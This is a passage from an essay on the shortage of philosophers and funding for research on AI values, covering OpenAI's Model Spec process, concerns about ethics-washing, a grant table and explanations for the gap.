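These lists are incomplete, and some of the eight may work mostly on other subjects, such as whether AI systems have moral status. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark says in the University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026) that the company has just hired "a whole bunch" of philosophers, but he doesn't give a number. The Week also reports Sam Altman's claim that OpenAI employed "hundreds of moral philosophers" when it designed ChatGPT's rules. He probably meant that OpenAI had consulted them, because its own account of who writes the rules is much more modest.

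OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that dozens of people have contributed text to the Model Spec and many more, from research and engineering to legal and communications, comment on it. Most of them presumably do this alongside another job. Any employee can propose a change, and a group from several departments approves the final version.

OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead of its current models. It wants rules clear enough that two readers can agree whether a realistic answer breaks them. People who work on the document therefore have to turn disagreements about values into text that colleagues can test, and do so fairly quickly. OpenAI reports that this helps, because staff often reach real consensus once they have written down the trade-offs precisely. This supports starting with legible questions. The approach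 is less useful for a problem like the weights in Szabo and Modgil's hospital, where an employee with three months could give only a provisional answer.

### Are employees free to ask whose values?

Someone who studies values for an AI company may find it awkward to question the company's authority. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, ranks instructions by source and places the company's most important rules above any developer or user request. One of its three stated goals is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate". An employee can argue that another body should write the top-level rules, but people at OpenAI would have to approve a change that takes control away from the company.

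OpenAI offers a moral argument for its hierarchy. If it trained models to obey only instructions it judged good for society, it would be deciding moral questions in a huge range of cases. The argument is reasonable, but it is mostly about how much freedom users should have, and it doesn't justify letting a company make the final decision on the exceptions.

The Week reports a suspicion that laboratories hire philosophers for "ethics-washing", to look more ethical than they are. In the University of Dundee's *From Dundee to Claude’s constitution* (2026), the philosopher Oisín Keohane says he thinks anyone who sells philosophy as a guarantee is overselling it, but that the question is no longer merely academic. He points out that Anthropic refused to let the US government use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The refusal shows that a company can act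 on its stated values to its own disadvantage. But the company made that decision itself, so it is weak evidence of what would happen to a philosopher who disagreed with a company decision.

The best evidence that employees have some freedom is *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a paper by Edelman, Lowe and many others, including Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind. The paper argues that an AI system can do harm even if it perfectly follows the intentions of the organisation that runs it, because those intentions may conflict with what other people value. Gabriel has thus publicly challenged the idea that serving the operator is enough, though in general terms and without singling out his employer. It is much harder to find a case in which such an employee changed who makes the final decision.

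Working outside a company doesn't remove the problem if the company still funds the research. Sinnott-Armstrong, a university professor, told a reporter he couldn't discuss his OpenAI project and didn't say why. Researchers who want to criticise the laboratories' authority over AI's values are safest with funding from elsewhere, which is scarce.

### What outsiders receive

| Funder | Recipient | Amount | When |
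|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton World Charity Foundation | Duke University | $205,147 | 2018–2020 |
| OpenAI | Ten democratic teams | $1 million | 2023 |
| OpenAI | Duke University | $1 million | Three years, to 2025 |
| ARIA | Six teams on society and AI | £3.4 million | – |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | AI & Democracy Foundation | $195,000 | 2025 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Meaning Alignment Institute | $149,000 | 2025 |

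These grants come to about $7 million. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the UK Alignment Project alone, and Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution was more than twenty times as large. The table is bound to miss some grants, and it leaves out the salaries of professors who study these questions as part of an ordinary university job. It also overcounts, since some of ARIA's six teams work on subjects such as law or privacy. Even if the true total were three times as high, it would be small compared with the budgets for technical work.

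Universities also train people for the subject. York has a doctoral programme in safe AI and postgraduate courses in the philosophy of AI. Northeastern University's *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers* describes a nine-week summer programme that teaches graduate students in ethics and the philosophy of science about AI and computation. The university presents the programme partly as a source of the skills that AI firms want. A student who takes that route has a decent chance of a job, most likely with an employer that has already published its own view of what its models should value.

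### Four explanations for the shortage

The eight philosophers, the four core contributors to OpenAI's survey and the equivalent of five researchers around the Meaning Alignment Institute total 17. The true number is certainly higher, but interpretability alone has hundreds of researchers. The shortage could come from too little money, too few applicants, too few supervisors, or proposals that evaluators can't judge.

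A lack of applicants is the least convincing explanation. OpenAI had about a hundred applicants for every grant, and the Meaning Alignment Institute has built a network of researchers without offering them salaries. But OpenAI is a famous company and was offering a defined task lasting a few months, so its applicant numbers don't show how many people would spend years on an open question. At least one philosopher told Wei Dai that they had considered such questions and preferred other work.

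Money clearly limits the defined projects. If only 50 of OpenAI's applicants were good enough, funding the other 40 would have cost $4 million, a fortieth of the grant to Resolution. But donors have far more than $4 million available for AI safety, so this explanation mostly leaves open why so little of that money reaches research on values.

Funders favour measurable projects in large part because proposals about values are hard to judge. OpenAI could identify good applications because it had turned a question about values into a task with visible results and had brought in experts on democracy to assess them. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, the six evaluators on the Main Track recommended nothing for either the Meaning Alignment Institute or the AI & Democracy Foundation. The three on the Fairness Track, including Kasirzadeh, recommended $116,000 for the first and $195,000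 for the second. This rough comparison shows how much a recommendation depends on who evaluates the application. It doesn't prove that the Main Track's evaluators were unable to judge the two applications, since they may have understood both and preferred other uses of the money. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call fits the same pattern, since its staff favoured areas they knew and none of the 21 areas it listed was about values.

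There is less evidence about supervisors. MATS has no track named after values. The same few experts also fill several roles. Kasirzadeh, for example, has evaluated grants, works at Google DeepMind and is acknowledged in OpenAI's report on its ten teams. When a laboratory hires such an expert, students elsewhere may lose a potential supervisor. The Meaning Alignment Institute warns volunteers that it may be slow to evaluate talented people who have no relevant publications, which suggests that its experienced researchers are short of time too. More grants for beginners would increase the demand for experienced researchers' time, whereas a few permanent university posts would pay for both research and supervision.
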